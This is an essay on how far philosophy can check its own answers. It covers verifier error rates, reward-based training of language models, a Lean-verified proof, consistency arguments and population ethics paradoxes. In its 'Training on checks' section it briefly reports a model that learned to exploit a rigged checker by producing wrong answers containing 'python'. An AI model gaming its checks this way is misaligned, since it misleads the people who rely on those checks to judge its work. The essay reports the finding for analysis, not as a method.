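# Partial verification in philosophy: consistency, counterexamples and convergence

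## What counts as verification, and what makes a question philosophical

Philosophers ask, for example, what knowledge is, whether people have free will and how one ought to act. They answer with arguments, and some of their disputes have lasted more than two thousand years. Mathematicians argue too, but they can check a disputed proof line by line until they find the mistake, and an engineer who gets a load wrong will eventually see the beam bend. People often say that philosophy lacks this kind of feedback, and that philosophers therefore cannot tell when they have gone wrong.

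A *verifier*, or check, is any procedure that accepts or rejects a proposed answer, an argument, or a single step in an argument. Examples include an answer key, a suite of software tests, and a referee. When someone knows the answer independently and can mark a proposed answer against it, the known answer is called the *ground truth*.

### Two kinds of error

A verifier can pass something bad, which is a *false acceptance*, or fail something good, which is a *false rejection*. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, surveyed 58 studies of the automatic checks that researchers use on language models. They define the two error rates as probabilities: the chance that the check passes an answer given that the answer is wrong, and the chance that it fails an answer given that the answer is right. The rates can come apart widely, as some of the figures they collected for mathematics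 problems show. (A *judge model* is a language model that someone uses to grade answers or arguments.)

| Check | False acceptance (wrong answers that pass) | False rejection (right answers that fail) |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules that compare an answer with the key | 0% | 10.4% |
| A judge model, on the same set of problems | 33.6% | 16.2% |
| A model trained to score answers, on a different set with deliberately corrupted answers | 2.0% | 39.2% |

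Checkers that use fixed rules err mostly by rejecting correct answers. For example, they may reject 1/2 when the answer key has 0.5. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, found that more than 99% of the answers that common rule-based checkers accepted were correct, but that the checkers rejected 14% of correct answers on average. They also rejected correct answers more often as the models being tested got stronger.

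Neither rate is meaningful without knowing what the check is for. Passing a pupil who reaches the right number by bad reasoning is correct if the aim is right numbers but, as Gupta and Joshi point out, a false acceptance if the aim is good reasoning. In philosophy, a logician who certifies an argument as *valid* certifies only that its conclusion must be true if its premises are. The certificate can be correct even when a premise is false and the argument is not *sound* (valid, with true premises). A reader who then takes the certificate as support for the conclusion makes a false acceptance that the logician did not make. A validity check is therefore a *partial verifier*, meaning that it catches some errors but cannot by itself establish that an answer is true.

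Checks also differ in what they test. An answer key tests the conclusion, and a teacher who reads through the working tests the steps. One can also test the reasoner, by measuring how often a person or a machine has been right on questions with known answers, and extend some trust to their answers on other questions. Of the three, only this last check helps when nobody can mark the answer or follow the argument, though it is unclear how far the trust should extend.

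How much time and effort a check takes is separate from whether there is a ground truth to check against. Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, gives the example of a sudoku, which takes a long time to solve and almost none to check. A diet of only bison and broccoli is easy to propose, but it would take years to find out whether it does people good. Preparation can also reduce the work of checking, since a competition problem that is laborious to mark from scratch becomes trivial to mark once the examiner has a key. The diet has a ground truth even though it takes years to establish. In philosophy, a competent reader can test a short argument for validity in a few minutes but tends to have no ground truth against which to check the conclusion.

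### Training on checks

Companies also train language models with *verifiable rewards*, which are training signals that an automatic check computes, for instance by comparing a final answer with a key, running a program or checking a proof. The Chinese company DeepSeek described its procedure in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). For each question the model produces 16 attempts. A program rewards each attempt for a right final answer and for the required layout, and nobody marks the reasoning at any point. The training algorithm then subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's reward and divides by the standard deviation. If 4 of the 16 attempts are right and all get the same layout reward, each right attempt scores about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6, and the algorithm adjusts the model to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. If all 16 are right, or all wrong, the scores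 are zero and the model learns nothing from that question. During training, the model's average single-attempt accuracy on the AIME 2024, an American school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

This works surprisingly well even with a poor check, if the errors are random. In one experiment in Gupta and Joshi's survey, researchers reversed the rewards on 40% of the questions, and the model still reached 72% on a standard test, against 76% with correct rewards. Errors that a model can learn to trigger are much worse. When experimenters rigged a checker for arithmetic problems to pass wrong answers containing the word "python", the model's accuracy ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% with an unrigged checker. So a check with a low error rate on a fixed set of answers can still be a bad one to train against if its few errors have a pattern. When training a model on philosophy, the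 worry would be a check that passes any fluent and confident answer.

### A proof that computers checked

Checking formal proofs comes closest to complete verification. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, describes a formal proof as one checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. Such a proof has too many steps to check by hand, so mathematicians use a *proof assistant*, a program that checks every step. Most of them prefer Lean.

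On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns how prime numbers thin out among larger numbers (Yates, *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths*, 2026). The proof was 17 million lines of Lean code. A day later the people who maintain Lean and its mathematical library, Mathlib, certified it as correct. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) describes their checks. Dozens of people compiled the code and got the same result. Two independent tools confirmed that its final theorem exactly matched Mathlib's statement of the hypothesis. Several proof checkers, written by different people in different programming languages, then went through the proof itself.

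Using several checkers helps because every Lean proof has to pass through a small trusted program, the kernel, and a bug in the kernel could let a false proof through. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) recounts that AI models became very good at finding such bugs during 2026. This led him to write a checker that comes with a formal proof that, given the usual axioms of set theory, it cannot accept a false proof.

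Lean does not check whether the formal statement is the one that people meant. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a blog post by the mathematician Kevin Buzzard, gives a two-line example that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem: for all natural numbers a, b and c, and every n of at least 3, aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ. The code compiles, but the statement is false because Lean's natural numbers include zero, and a = b = c = 0 is a counterexample. This mistake is fairly harmless, since nobody will manage to prove a false statement. A mistake that makes the statement easier to prove is more dangerous. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) uses the theorem that every continuous function on a compact set (roughly, a closed and bounded one) attains its maximum, which means that some point has a value at least as high as every other point's. If "some point" and "every point" are swapped, the claim becomes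 that for every point there is some point with a value at least as high. That is true of any function, because the second point can be the same as the first.

Mismatches between code and claim are not rare. In October 2026 OpenAI released 290 results with accompanying Lean code. By the Xena post's count, the code for about 38 of them does not state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI had not claimed that it did. Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026), in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, ran automatic tests on five collections of formal problems and their variants and found 398 defects that a machine could certify. Some of the statements had contradictory premises, from which any conclusion follows.

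For the Riemann hypothesis, there was little danger that the formal statement differed from the intended one. A separate project, described in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, had added the statement to Mathlib, and experts in Lean and number theory had reviewed it carefully. But they still had to judge whether it meant what they intended, so even in the best case verification ends in a human judgment about meaning. Mathematicians can usually make that judgment with confidence because their concepts are already precise, whereas an argument about free will is much harder to put into logic. The checks also don't show why the hypothesis is true, as Torres (2026) notes in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, and in philosophy that explanation is often most of what people want.

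### Conceptual questions

In *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*, Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025) define a *conceptual question* as one that has no realistically accessible ground truth and no widely accepted method for resolving it, but on which people can still make progress by considering and debating arguments. One of their examples is whether a formal definition faithfully represents an intuitive idea. They consider most of philosophy to be conceptual in this sense, along with parts of many other subjects.

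Voting theory is a good test of the definition because it contains questions of both sorts. Suppose a method for combining voters' rankings into a group ranking must meet two requirements. If most voters prefer one candidate to another, the group's ranking must place that candidate higher, and the group's ranking must not run in a circle. These requirements are *consistent* if some method can satisfy both whatever the voters' rankings are. Suppose three voters rank the candidates A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. The first requirement then produces a circle, which the second forbids, so no method can satisfy both. This argument is easy to check. The question of consistency had an answer and an accepted method for finding it, so it is not conceptual.

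Whether a particular voting rule is fair is a conceptual question. In approval voting, for example, each voter may vote for as many candidates as they like, and supporters say this lets people vote honestly without thinking tactically. In one reply, printed by Cooper and colleagues, a voter named Alice likes A and B almost equally and detests C. Her most honest vote seems to be for both A and B, but if she is confident that C will lose and afraid that B will beat A, she does better to vote for A alone. This is real progress, because supporters might not have thought of the case and it refutes their defence as it stood. But it doesn't settle whether the rule is fair. A supporter can answer that a little tactical voting matters less than the splitting of votes between similar candidates, which approval voting reduces, and no proof or experiment will determine how much weight each consideration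 deserves.

Whether a certain chemical causes cancer is not a philosophical question, even if nobody finds out for thirty years. The chemical either causes cancer or doesn't, and scientists broadly agree on what kinds of evidence would bear on it. Difficulty doesn't show that a question is philosophical either. In September 2025, Cooper and colleagues listed the Riemann hypothesis as a plain example of a non-conceptual question, though it had been unsolved for 166 years and would not be settled for another fourteen months. They could do so because mathematicians already agreed on what would settle it.

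The definition is somewhat imprecise, because "realistically accessible" and "widely accepted" are matters of degree and change over time. Ruthenis, in *Towards the Operationalization of Philosophy & Wisdom*, calls philosophy "the study of confusing questions" and observes that when philosophers make a domain less confusing, it tends to become a field of its own, as physics and psychology did. If that is right, the questions left in philosophy are disproportionately those for which nobody has yet found a method, and any count of its failures should take that into account. Carlsmith, in *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, draws a slightly different boundary, around research that empirical feedback and formal methods cannot *easily* evaluate, and treats philosophy as a narrower domain within it. That wording seems to include questions whose answers are merely slow or expensive to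 get. It is more useful to treat those questions separately when asking what philosophy can check.

A sceptic will resist the definition's claim that arguments make progress, since there is no ground truth to show that they do. Philosophers do have several partial verifiers. They can test whether an argument is valid and whether a set of claims is consistent. They can translate an argument into a logical language with exact rules (*formalization*) and have a proof assistant check the steps. They can look for a *counterexample*, a real or imagined case for which a general claim or definition fails. They can ask whether experts' answers have *converged*, or drawn closer together over time. And they can rate the arguments for and against an answer without first agreeing on the answer.

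How much these checks can establish together depends on how much their errors overlap. If two checks each let through a fifth of bad arguments and their errors are independent, only one bad argument in twenty-five gets past both, but if they miss the same arguments, the second check adds nothing. The overlap is large among judge models. According to a result in Gupta and Joshi's survey, nine of the leading ones carry about as much information as two independent votes. Nine philosophers who learned the subject from the same examples, and who share the intuitions those examples were chosen to bring out, may also amount to fewer than nine independent votes.

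## The argument that philosophy has no feedback

The complaint that philosophers cannot tell when they have gone wrong is easier to assess with its premises written out.

1. People and machines improve reliably at a task only if some signal separates their better answers from their worse ones.
2. Answers to philosophical questions never meet such a signal.
3. So nobody should expect people or machines to improve reliably at philosophy.

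The argument is valid, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject a premise. The premise that improvement needs some signal is hard to deny. An archer who never finds out where the arrows land cannot correct their aim, and DeepSeek's model learned nothing from questions on which all its attempts scored the same.

Connor Leahy, then building an AI company, defended this premise in comments on *Meta Questions about Metaphilosophy*, a 2023 post by the computer engineer Wei Dai. Leahy thinks that people are very bad at long chains of abstract reasoning without regular contact with reality, and that they do best where feedback is plentiful and quick. Physicists, for example, build particle accelerators and space telescopes to understand the fundamentals. He recommends that philosophers get feedback by doing difficult things in the world, such as founding institutions and persuading people,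 and does not conclude that philosophy is hopeless.

Dai asked which philosophical questions this would clarify. Leahy's example was the question of why people do things. That question is empirical, and a founder whose company fails may well learn something about it. But a founder would learn little from success in business about whether it is wrong to lie to customers, since liars sometimes succeed, and nothing about free will.

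### None, slow or partial

People who say that philosophy lacks feedback can mean at least three things. The strongest claim is that nothing ever distinguishes better philosophical answers from worse ones. If that is true, philosophy has no feedback, and philosophers change their minds without any tendency toward better answers.

A weaker claim is that philosophy does get feedback, but very slowly. In the comments on *AI doing philosophy = AI generating hands?*, a 2024 post by Dai, one reader compared bad philosophy to economic policies that look good but are bad. The effects of bad policies tend to show up eventually in prices or unemployment, even if economists then argue about the cause. If philosophy were like this, people would get better at it over centuries. Machines that think fast could speed this up a lot if most of the time goes on working through arguments, but much less if people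 have to live under an idea for generations before they see what is wrong with it.

The weakest of the three claims is that philosophers get only partial feedback, which lets them recognize some bad answers but not identify the right one. They could then improve by discarding errors, but with no assurance that what remains is true or that they will ever narrow the answers to one.

The strongest claim, unlike the others, has the problem of being a philosophical claim that no experiment supports. Dai has made this point in online discussion, comparing the claim to logical positivism, an early twentieth-century doctrine that a statement is meaningful only if it is true by definition or testable by observation. The doctrine itself seems to be neither. Similarly, someone who argues that arguments cannot separate better philosophical answers from worse is relying on an argument to do exactly that.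 A critic can avoid this problem by claiming only that philosophers have settled very little so far, but that claim has to be checked against the historical record.

### Dai on hands and endless debate

In *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy* (2019), Dai describes philosophy as what people do with confusing questions they have no established method for answering. He also connects it with the ability to cope with situations unlike any they have met before. He says machine-learning systems tend to extrapolate to such situations more or less at random, whereas people sometimes notice that a case is unfamiliar and feel confused. They may feel this when they first ask whether insects matter morally. The confusion is already a modest kind of feedback, because it is a sign that their usual answer may not apply, though it doesn't show them which answer would be right.

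Dai thinks that philosophy may be a fully general way of solving problems, but one so slow that a person working alone has little chance of reaching justified confidence on many philosophical problems in a lifetime. He explains this by contrast with mathematics, where a proof can settle any debate, perhaps after a round or two of finding and fixing flaws. In philosophy there may be no number of rounds that is always enough, since an argument can meet an objection, the objection a reply, and so on. Chess has a similar structure, because a move is good only if there is a good answer to every reply, and to every reply to that answer. But a chess game ends, and the loser then knows that something went wrong, while philosophical debates have no such ending.

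He also compares philosophy to a kind of theoretical computer, proposed by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, that can revise what it has already written. It counts as solving a problem if it eventually stops revising and its last answer is correct, even if it never indicates that it has finished. For example, to determine whether a program will ever stop running, it can write "no", start the program, and change the answer to "yes" if the program stops. Its last answer is always right, but as long as it displays "no", nobody can tell whether that answer is final. Dai sees philosophers in much the same position, since their present view may be correct but a new argument may still overturn it.

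The comparison implies some feedback, so it doesn't support the claim that philosophy has none. The machine gets the right answer only because it receives a signal if the program stops. The onlookers cannot tell when no further signal is coming. This feedback is partial because it can overturn an answer but never confirm one.

Dai's 2024 post also compares philosophy to drawing hands. At the time, image generators such as Stable Diffusion drew excellent landscapes but terrible hands, with six fingers or two thumbs. The training images contained few clear views of hands, and hands took up only a small part of most pictures. Dai expected the problem to be manageable in the long run because people easily recognize a bad hand, hand anatomy is well understood, and developers can photograph more hands. Philosophy has similar difficulties, since good examples are scarce and much of what people label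 "philosophy" is unhelpful, but it has none of these advantages. Dai later noted that AI-drawn hands had become much better, as he had predicted, but this improvement doesn't test the comparison's claim about philosophy.

Readers disagreed about how good the feedback on pictures was in the first place. One suspected that the landscapes were as bad as the hands and that people were less sensitive to the errors. Another thought hands really were harder, and pointed out that people often miss serious mistakes even there, such as a figure with two left hands. If the suspicion about landscapes is right, it suggests a worse danger for philosophy than the one Dai started from. A machine's makers would try to fix philosophical errors as obvious as a six-fingered hand, but nobody would see a need to fix errors like those in the landscapes, because readers would be pleased with the writing.

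Another reader said that "no good training data" could mean two things. Good philosophy might exist and be recognizable but take a lot of work to find and organize, or nobody might be able to tell good philosophy from bad well enough to say that good examples exist. Dai replied that he gave some credence to each. Only the second supports the no-feedback argument, because in the first case competent readers could give feedback if someone paid them to.

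Elsewhere Dai has suggested that the lack of clear and quick feedback may be what makes a problem philosophical. This would fit how subjects such as physics have left philosophy. But if one adopts it as a definition, the premise that philosophy lacks feedback becomes true by definition, and one would still have to check which of the questions that philosophers actually study meet it. Dai does not hold the strongest version of the premise either, since the words "clear" and "quick" leave room for feedback that is murky or slow, and he believes that people do make progress, very slowly, on questions such as what to value for its own sake.

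### Is philosophy exceptional?

Timothy Williamson, a former Wykeham Professor of Logic at Oxford, thinks that philosophers and their critics both exaggerate the differences between philosophy and science. *Automating philosophy if Timothy Williamson is correct* (2026) sets out his view that philosophy is a science, though, like mathematics, not a natural one. He thinks it differs from other sciences no more than they differ from one another, and that theoretical physics may be closer to philosophy than to experimental physics. He also thinks philosophy progresses through the small contributions of thousands of researchers, some of them mediocre. When someone claims that philosophy differs from the other sciences, he usually replies that the claim misdescribes philosophy or the other sciences, or that the difference is minor.

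This argument works well against a crude version of the complaint. Philosophers mostly do not run experiments, but neither do mathematicians, so the lack of experiments cannot be what prevents reliable improvement. Williamson also advises philosophers on how to expose their theories to correction. Restall (2025), in *Must Do “Must Do Better” Better*, summarizes this advice as preferring precision to profundity, building formal models that make testable predictions where possible, and accepting constraints from other disciplines. A philosopher who follows it gets feedback, because a model can make a wrong prediction and a theory of time can conflict with physics.

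Restall, a philosopher and logician at St Andrews, admires much of this but objects to conclusions Williamson has reached, such as that everything that exists exists necessarily. Restall argues that these conclusions depend on an idiosyncratic understanding of logic and of semantics (the theory of meaning), and that a more orthodox understanding undercuts the case for them. If he is right, two careful philosophers can apply the same standards of rigour and get different results, because they disagree about which logic to use when checking arguments. Mathematicians have had disputes of this kind too, but nearly all of them work with the same logic and axioms.

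Williamson also denies that philosophers chiefly study words or concepts. He thinks a philosopher of knowledge studies knowledge itself, as an ornithologist studies birds. One reader of the 2026 post replied that parthood (the relation between a part and a whole) is far less obviously distinct from our concept of it than birds are from our concept of birds. This matters for feedback because an ornithologist with a mistaken theory of migration will see birds arrive in a month the theory didn't predict, whereas it is hard to think of an observation that would conflict as clearly with a mistaken theory of parthood.

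According to the 2026 post, if Williamson is right, an AI that can automate the natural and formal sciences should be able to automate philosophy as well, since the methods overlap and many copies could work on small problems at once. But the post's author thinks Dai is more likely to be right, though without much confidence.

Dai replied in the comments that people understand the nature of science and mathematics much better than the nature of philosophy. His examples were logic and set theory for mathematics and Solomonoff induction for science. Solomonoff induction is an idealized rule for prediction that considers every hypothesis a computer program could express, gives more weight to those with shorter programs, and discards those that conflict with the data. Dai admitted that these formal theories are far from perfect, but he said philosophy has nothing remotely like them and asked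 how Williamson would explain that if philosophy is just another science.

This difference is real but probably matters less than Dai suggests. Physicists and mathematicians improved for centuries before anyone wrote these theories down, and no computer can carry out Solomonoff induction exactly. They could improve without a theory of their own method because they still discovered failed predictions and broken proofs. If philosophy is exceptional in a way that prevents improvement, the more likely reason is that philosophers discover their mistakes less often.

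### Knowledge that nobody can verify

Another reply accepts that nobody can verify philosophical answers, but denies that this prevents people from knowing them. The pseudonymous essayist Bentham's Bulldog argues this in *Can AI do philosophy?* (2026), a guest essay for the research organization Forethought. According to the essay, people know that stars continue to exist after they move beyond the visible universe, and that the universe is billions of years old and did not come into existence five minutes ago with every appearance of age. The author also claims to know that no leprechaun appeared in the bedroom two minutes ago and then vanished.

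A reader on Forethought's site objected that the belief about stars is empirical. Well-tested physics implies that the edge of the visible universe depends only on how fast things recede from us and how fast light travels, and that observers elsewhere would see different edges, so nothing happens to a star when it crosses ours. The reader is right about the stars, but the objection doesn't apply to the five-minute universe. That hypothesis includes all the fossils, memories and starlight we observe, so no observation could count against it. People reject it because it is gratuitous, and because a four-minute universe would fit the evidence equally well. The belief about stars also relies on some preference for simpler theories, since one could always add a law that stars vanish once nobody can see them. The examples therefore show that people can have good reason to prefer one answer to another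 when no possible observation would decide between them.

It is less clear that they help with disputed questions. In each example, someone invented the rival hypothesis to be undetectable, and there is no other reason to believe it, but the rival views in a philosophical dispute usually have reasons behind them. Bentham's Bulldog also claims to know the answer to the Sleeping Beauty problem, which makes it a good test. Experimenters put Beauty to sleep on Sunday and toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they wake her on Monday only. If it lands tails, they wake her on Monday, erase her memory of that day, and wake her again on Tuesday. When she wakes, how confident should she be that the coin landed heads? "Halfers" say 1/2, because the coin is fair and she knew all along that she would wake up. "Thirders", including Bentham's Bulldog, say 1/3.

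Anyone can run this experiment on a computer. In 1,000 runs there will be about 500 awakenings after heads and 1,000 after tails, so about a third of the awakenings follow heads. Halfers accept these numbers. Suppose the experimenters fine Beauty in proportion to the square of her error. If they fine her at every awakening, she does best on average by saying 1/3, but if they fine her once per run, she does best by saying 1/2. The simulation can therefore support either side, depending on how often she is fined, and the original question is more or less which of these schemes is relevant to what she ought to believe. A preference for simple theories doesn't help much either, because both sides have simple arguments.

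Newcomb's problem is similar. A very reliable predictor has put a million dollars in a closed box if it predicted that you would take only that box, and nothing if it predicted that you would also take an open box containing $1,000. People who take only the closed box leave richer on average. One reader of the 2026 post on Williamson was surprised that somebody could admit this and still defend taking both boxes. But as another reader pointed out, this is practically given in the problem, so people who defend taking both boxes have already taken it into account. They commonly argue that the money is already in the closed box or it isn't, so taking both always brings $1,000 more. Building the predictor and handing out the money would not settle the dispute, because both sides already agree about who would get what.

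The essay has other examples that are more convincing as philosophical knowledge than the answer to Sleeping Beauty. Its author thinks philosophers now plausibly know that logical positivism is false, and that average utilitarianism, which ranks outcomes by people's average well-being, is not the right moral view. Average utilitarianism implies that if everyone alive is in agony, adding people whose agony is slightly milder makes things better, which most people find very hard to accept. But both examples only reject a view, and someone who gives up average utilitarianism still has many other moral theories to choose from.

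The essay also argues that evolution selected people for reproducing, not for being right about ethics, but gave them a general intelligence that they can also use for philosophy. If so, the feedback that makes someone better at philosophy can come from other tasks, provided that the skills carry over. It is hard to know how far they do. Bentham's Bulldog concedes that careful reasoning might only make a person's beliefs more coherent while leaving mistaken starting points in place, and gives about a 60% chance that people could in principle build AIs that discover the right answers to important moral questions. Dai is more doubtful. In a 2023 remark that the post on Williamson quotes, he finds it suspicious that the same AI methods would happen to work equally well for science and philosophy when people's own methods in the two look so different.

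### What is left of the premise

The no-feedback argument depends on an ambiguity in the word "signal". The experiment with reversed rewards showed that even without ground truth, a weak signal can be enough for improvement if its errors are random. The premise about philosophy therefore has to rule out even a weak signal of this kind. The usual evidence for it is that philosophers have no answer key, which is true of most of their questions but doesn't rule out a weak signal.

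The claim that philosophy has no feedback at all is false, because a philosopher whose theory implies a contradiction can discover that it is wrong without knowing which theory is right. The claim that feedback is merely slow does not fit cases like Sleeping Beauty, because nobody expects an event in the next thousand years to reveal the answer. A better argument might turn up, but philosophers would have to judge it the same way they judge the present ones.

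The partial version of the argument still holds. On at least some philosophical questions, the available signals rule out some answers but leave several others that nobody knows how to decide between. This supports a much weaker conclusion than the original argument did. Suppose there are ten rival theories, one of them true, and philosophers eliminate six of the false ones. Someone who picks at random from the remaining four has a 25% chance of being right instead of 10%, and nobody needed an answer key. But this calculation assumes that the true theory was among the original ten and that no faulty check eliminated it, and philosophers cannot tell from the shrinking list whether either assumption holds.

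## What validity and consistency checks can rule out

A contradiction among someone's beliefs means that at least one of them is false, and counting shows how much this narrows things down. Consider three claims about free will:

1. Earlier events and the laws of nature determine everything that people do.
2. Nobody can act freely if earlier events and the laws of nature determine what they do.
3. Some people act freely.

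Any two of these claims can be true together, but all three cannot. This inconsistency rules out only one of the eight possible combinations of true and false, and it doesn't show which claim is false. If all eight combinations seemed equally likely beforehand, the chance that any particular claim is true drops only from 50% to 43%, because each claim is true in three of the seven remaining combinations.

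The check is more useful to somebody with strong opinions. At most two of the three claims can be true, so a person's probabilities for them should add up to at most 2. Someone who is 90% confident of each has a total of 2.7 and has to reduce it by at least 0.7, but they may take it all from one claim or spread it over the three. The limit loosens as the list grows. If ten claims cannot all be true, their probabilities can still add up to 9, so a person may be 90% confident of every one.

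### Turning an argument round

An argument is valid exactly when its premises are inconsistent with the denial of its conclusion, so checking validity is a way of checking consistency. The first two claims about free will imply that nobody acts freely. Someone who is sure of both will accept that conclusion. Someone who is surer that people act freely will instead infer that at least one of the premises is false. Neither has made a logical mistake. They disagree about which claim is least credible, and the argument's validity has no bearing on that.

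Premises in philosophy are rarely certain, and the doubts about them add up. A claim's uncertainty is the probability that it is false. In a valid argument, the conclusion's uncertainty cannot exceed the sum of the premises' uncertainties. The conclusion can be false only if at least one premise is false, and the probability of that is no greater than the sum of the probabilities that each premise is false. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic and Probability* (2013), Patrick Suppes first proved this limit in 1966, and the philosopher Ernest Adams built a theory on it.

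If a valid argument has four premises, each 90% probable, the uncertainties add up to 40%, so the argument guarantees only that its conclusion is at least 60% probable. The probability can be as low as 60% if the argument needs every premise and no two premises are ever false together. If the premises are independent, the chance that all four are true is about 66%. The conclusion may also be likely for reasons outside the argument. With ten such premises, the uncertainties add up to 100%, so the argument no longer guarantees the conclusion any probability above zero.

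A conclusion is safer when the evidence for it is redundant. In *On the Uncertainties Transmitted from Premises to Conclusions in Deductive Inferences*, Adams and Levine imagine a telephone survey in which 629 of 1,000 people report that they are Democrats. Together the reports imply that exactly 629 are Democrats, but a single wrong report could make that false. The claim that at least 600 are Democrats is much safer, because it is false only if 30 or more of the 629 reports are wrong. If each report has a 1% chance of being wrong, this weaker claim has a probability of at least about 79%, however the errors are related, while no probability above zero is guaranteed for the exact figure. A philosopher with several separate arguments for a modest conclusion is therefore usually better placed than one with a long chain of premises leading to a striking one.

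### The mere addition paradox

Population ethics, the study of how to rank outcomes in which different numbers of people exist, has some of the most thoroughly worked-out inconsistencies in philosophy. The philosopher Derek Parfit set out the best-known one in 1984. A Pomona College course handout (2021) presents it using numbers for quality of life, where any number above zero means a life worth living.

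| Population | People and quality of life | Total | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 people at 1.0 | 100 | 1.0 |
| A+ | 100 people at 1.0 and 100 others at 0.4 | 140 | 0.7 |
| B | 200 people at 0.8 | 160 | 0.8 |

A+ contains everyone in A, just as well off as before, plus a hundred people whose lives are worth living. Adding them doesn't seem to make things worse. B has as many people as A+, with higher total and average welfare and no inequality, so B seems better than A+. It follows that B is better than A.

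Each repetition of the two steps doubles the population and cuts the quality of life by a fifth. After twenty rounds there are about 105 million people with a quality of life just above 0.01, and the argument implies that this population is better than the original hundred. Parfit called the general result the Repugnant Conclusion: for any population of at least ten billion people with very good lives, some much larger population would be better even though its members' lives are barely worth living.

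Arrhenius (2013) writes in *Repugnant Conclusion* that most philosophers seem to agree with Parfit that this is unacceptable, but they have tried to block the argument at different points. Average utilitarians reject the first step because A+ has lower average welfare than A, though their view still has its implausible implication about people in agony. Others say that A and A+ cannot be ranked against each other. In that case, A+ is not worse than A, but something better than A+ need not be better than A.

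Another proposal is that adding a life makes an outcome worse if the life falls below some critical level of quality, even when it is worth living. Parfit (2016), in *Can We Avoid the Repugnant Conclusion?*, objected that enough such lives would then be worse than fewer lives full of suffering, and he could not see how that view could be true. The philosophers Larry Temkin and Stuart Rachels have questioned whether "better than" is transitive, that is, whether C must be better than A whenever B is better than A and C is better than B.

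Huemer (2008), in *In Defence of Repugnance*, treats Parfit's reasoning as a proof and thinks the intuition against its conclusion is among the best candidates for revision. So philosophers have, between them, given up almost every claim that leads to the contradiction, while largely agreeing that the contradiction is there.

### Arrhenius's theorem

One might suspect that some premise in the paradox is simply a bad one. The Swedish philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius has spent years replacing the premises with weaker ones that are harder to deny. Arrhenius (2011), in *The Impossibility of a Satisfactory Population Ethics*, proves that no ranking of populations can meet five conditions, which in plain words are roughly these:

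- **Egalitarian Dominance.** If two populations are the same size, and everyone in the first is equally well off and better off than anyone in the second, the first is better.
- **General Non-Extreme Priority.** A slight loss to one person is acceptable if it lets enough other people have excellent lives instead of lives barely worth living.
- **Non-Elitism.** A slight loss to one of the best-off people is acceptable if it brings enough worse-off people up to that person's new level.
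- **Weak Non-Sadism.** There is some number of bad lives such that adding them is never better than adding people whose lives are worth living.
- **Weak Quality Addition.** There is some number of excellent lives, and some number of terrible ones, such that adding the excellent lives is at least as good as adding the terrible ones along with any number of lives barely worth living.

The last condition is weaker than a ban on the Repugnant Conclusion. Someone could accept that enough lives barely worth living outweigh a smaller number of excellent lives, but deny that this is still true when the larger population also includes many lives of torment.

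The proof leads round in a circle, like the voters' preferences among three candidates. Take a huge population, Modest, in which everyone has the same life, a little better than barely worth living. Meagre has the same number of people, all slightly worse off. By Egalitarian Dominance, Modest is better than Meagre. But the other conditions lead from Meagre back to Modest:

1. Meagre is at least as good as a population with some excellent lives and a great many lives barely worth living. (Non-Elitism, applied repeatedly.)
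2. That population is at least as good as one with the same excellent lives and a certain number of bad ones. (Weak Non-Sadism.)
3. That one is at least as good as a population with fewer excellent lives and some modest ones in place of the rest. (General Non-Extreme Priority, applied repeatedly.)
4. That one is at least as good as Modest. (Weak Quality Addition, with help from General Non-Extreme Priority.)

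So Meagre is at least as good as Modest and also worse than it, which is impossible.

Arrhenius says the theorem shows that at least one of our considered moral beliefs is false, and that we therefore seem forced to conclude that no moral theory can be justified. The first claim is true of anyone who accepts all five conditions and thinks that "at least as good as" is transitive. The second doesn't follow, because a person can give up one of the conditions and build a theory on the others. The five conditions and transitivity cannot all be true, but a person could still be 83% confident of each of the six. The theorem only makes it unreasonable to be nearly certain of all of them.

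Giving up transitivity seems the smallest concession, since it leaves all five judgments in place. Some philosophers, including John Broome, regard transitivity as part of the meaning of "better than", in which case nobody can give it up. Arrhenius is inclined to agree, and also argues that one can restate the theorem in terms of what people ought to choose, without assuming transitivity, and that the result is a situation in which every available choice is wrong.

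The proof also makes an assumption that is easy to miss, that a finite number of slight losses can take people from modest lives to bad ones, as happens in the third step of the circle. Arrhenius assumes that there are only finitely many levels of welfare between any two, and argues that nothing important depends on this. Critics have since described a ranking that meets all five conditions by denying that slight losses can always add up to a large one. Suppose that love and autonomy outweigh any quantity of mild pleasure, and that no difference in love or autonomy is ever slight. Then losing a little pleasure at a time never turns a life rich in love into one without it. Philosophers have repaired the theorem by replacing each slight loss with a slightly higher risk of a larger loss, which restores the contradiction even on this view.

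Thomas, in *Reconstructing Arrhenius's Impossibility Theorems*, gave much shorter proofs, which also corrected an apparent problem in the proof Arrhenius favours. Validity checks done by hand can go wrong. Theorem provers, which are programs that search for proofs, have found inconsistencies in philosophical axioms that human readers had missed.

### What 29 researchers agreed

In 2021 a group of 29 philosophers, economists and others published a joint statement on the Repugnant Conclusion. Zuber, Venkatesh and colleagues (2021), in *What Should We Agree on about the Repugnant Conclusion?*, agreed on three points:

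- An approach to population ethics is not inadequate merely because it implies the Repugnant Conclusion.
- The fact that many plausible principles imply the conclusion is no reason to doubt that ethics exists or is coherent.
- Other properties of an approach matter too and may prove decisive.

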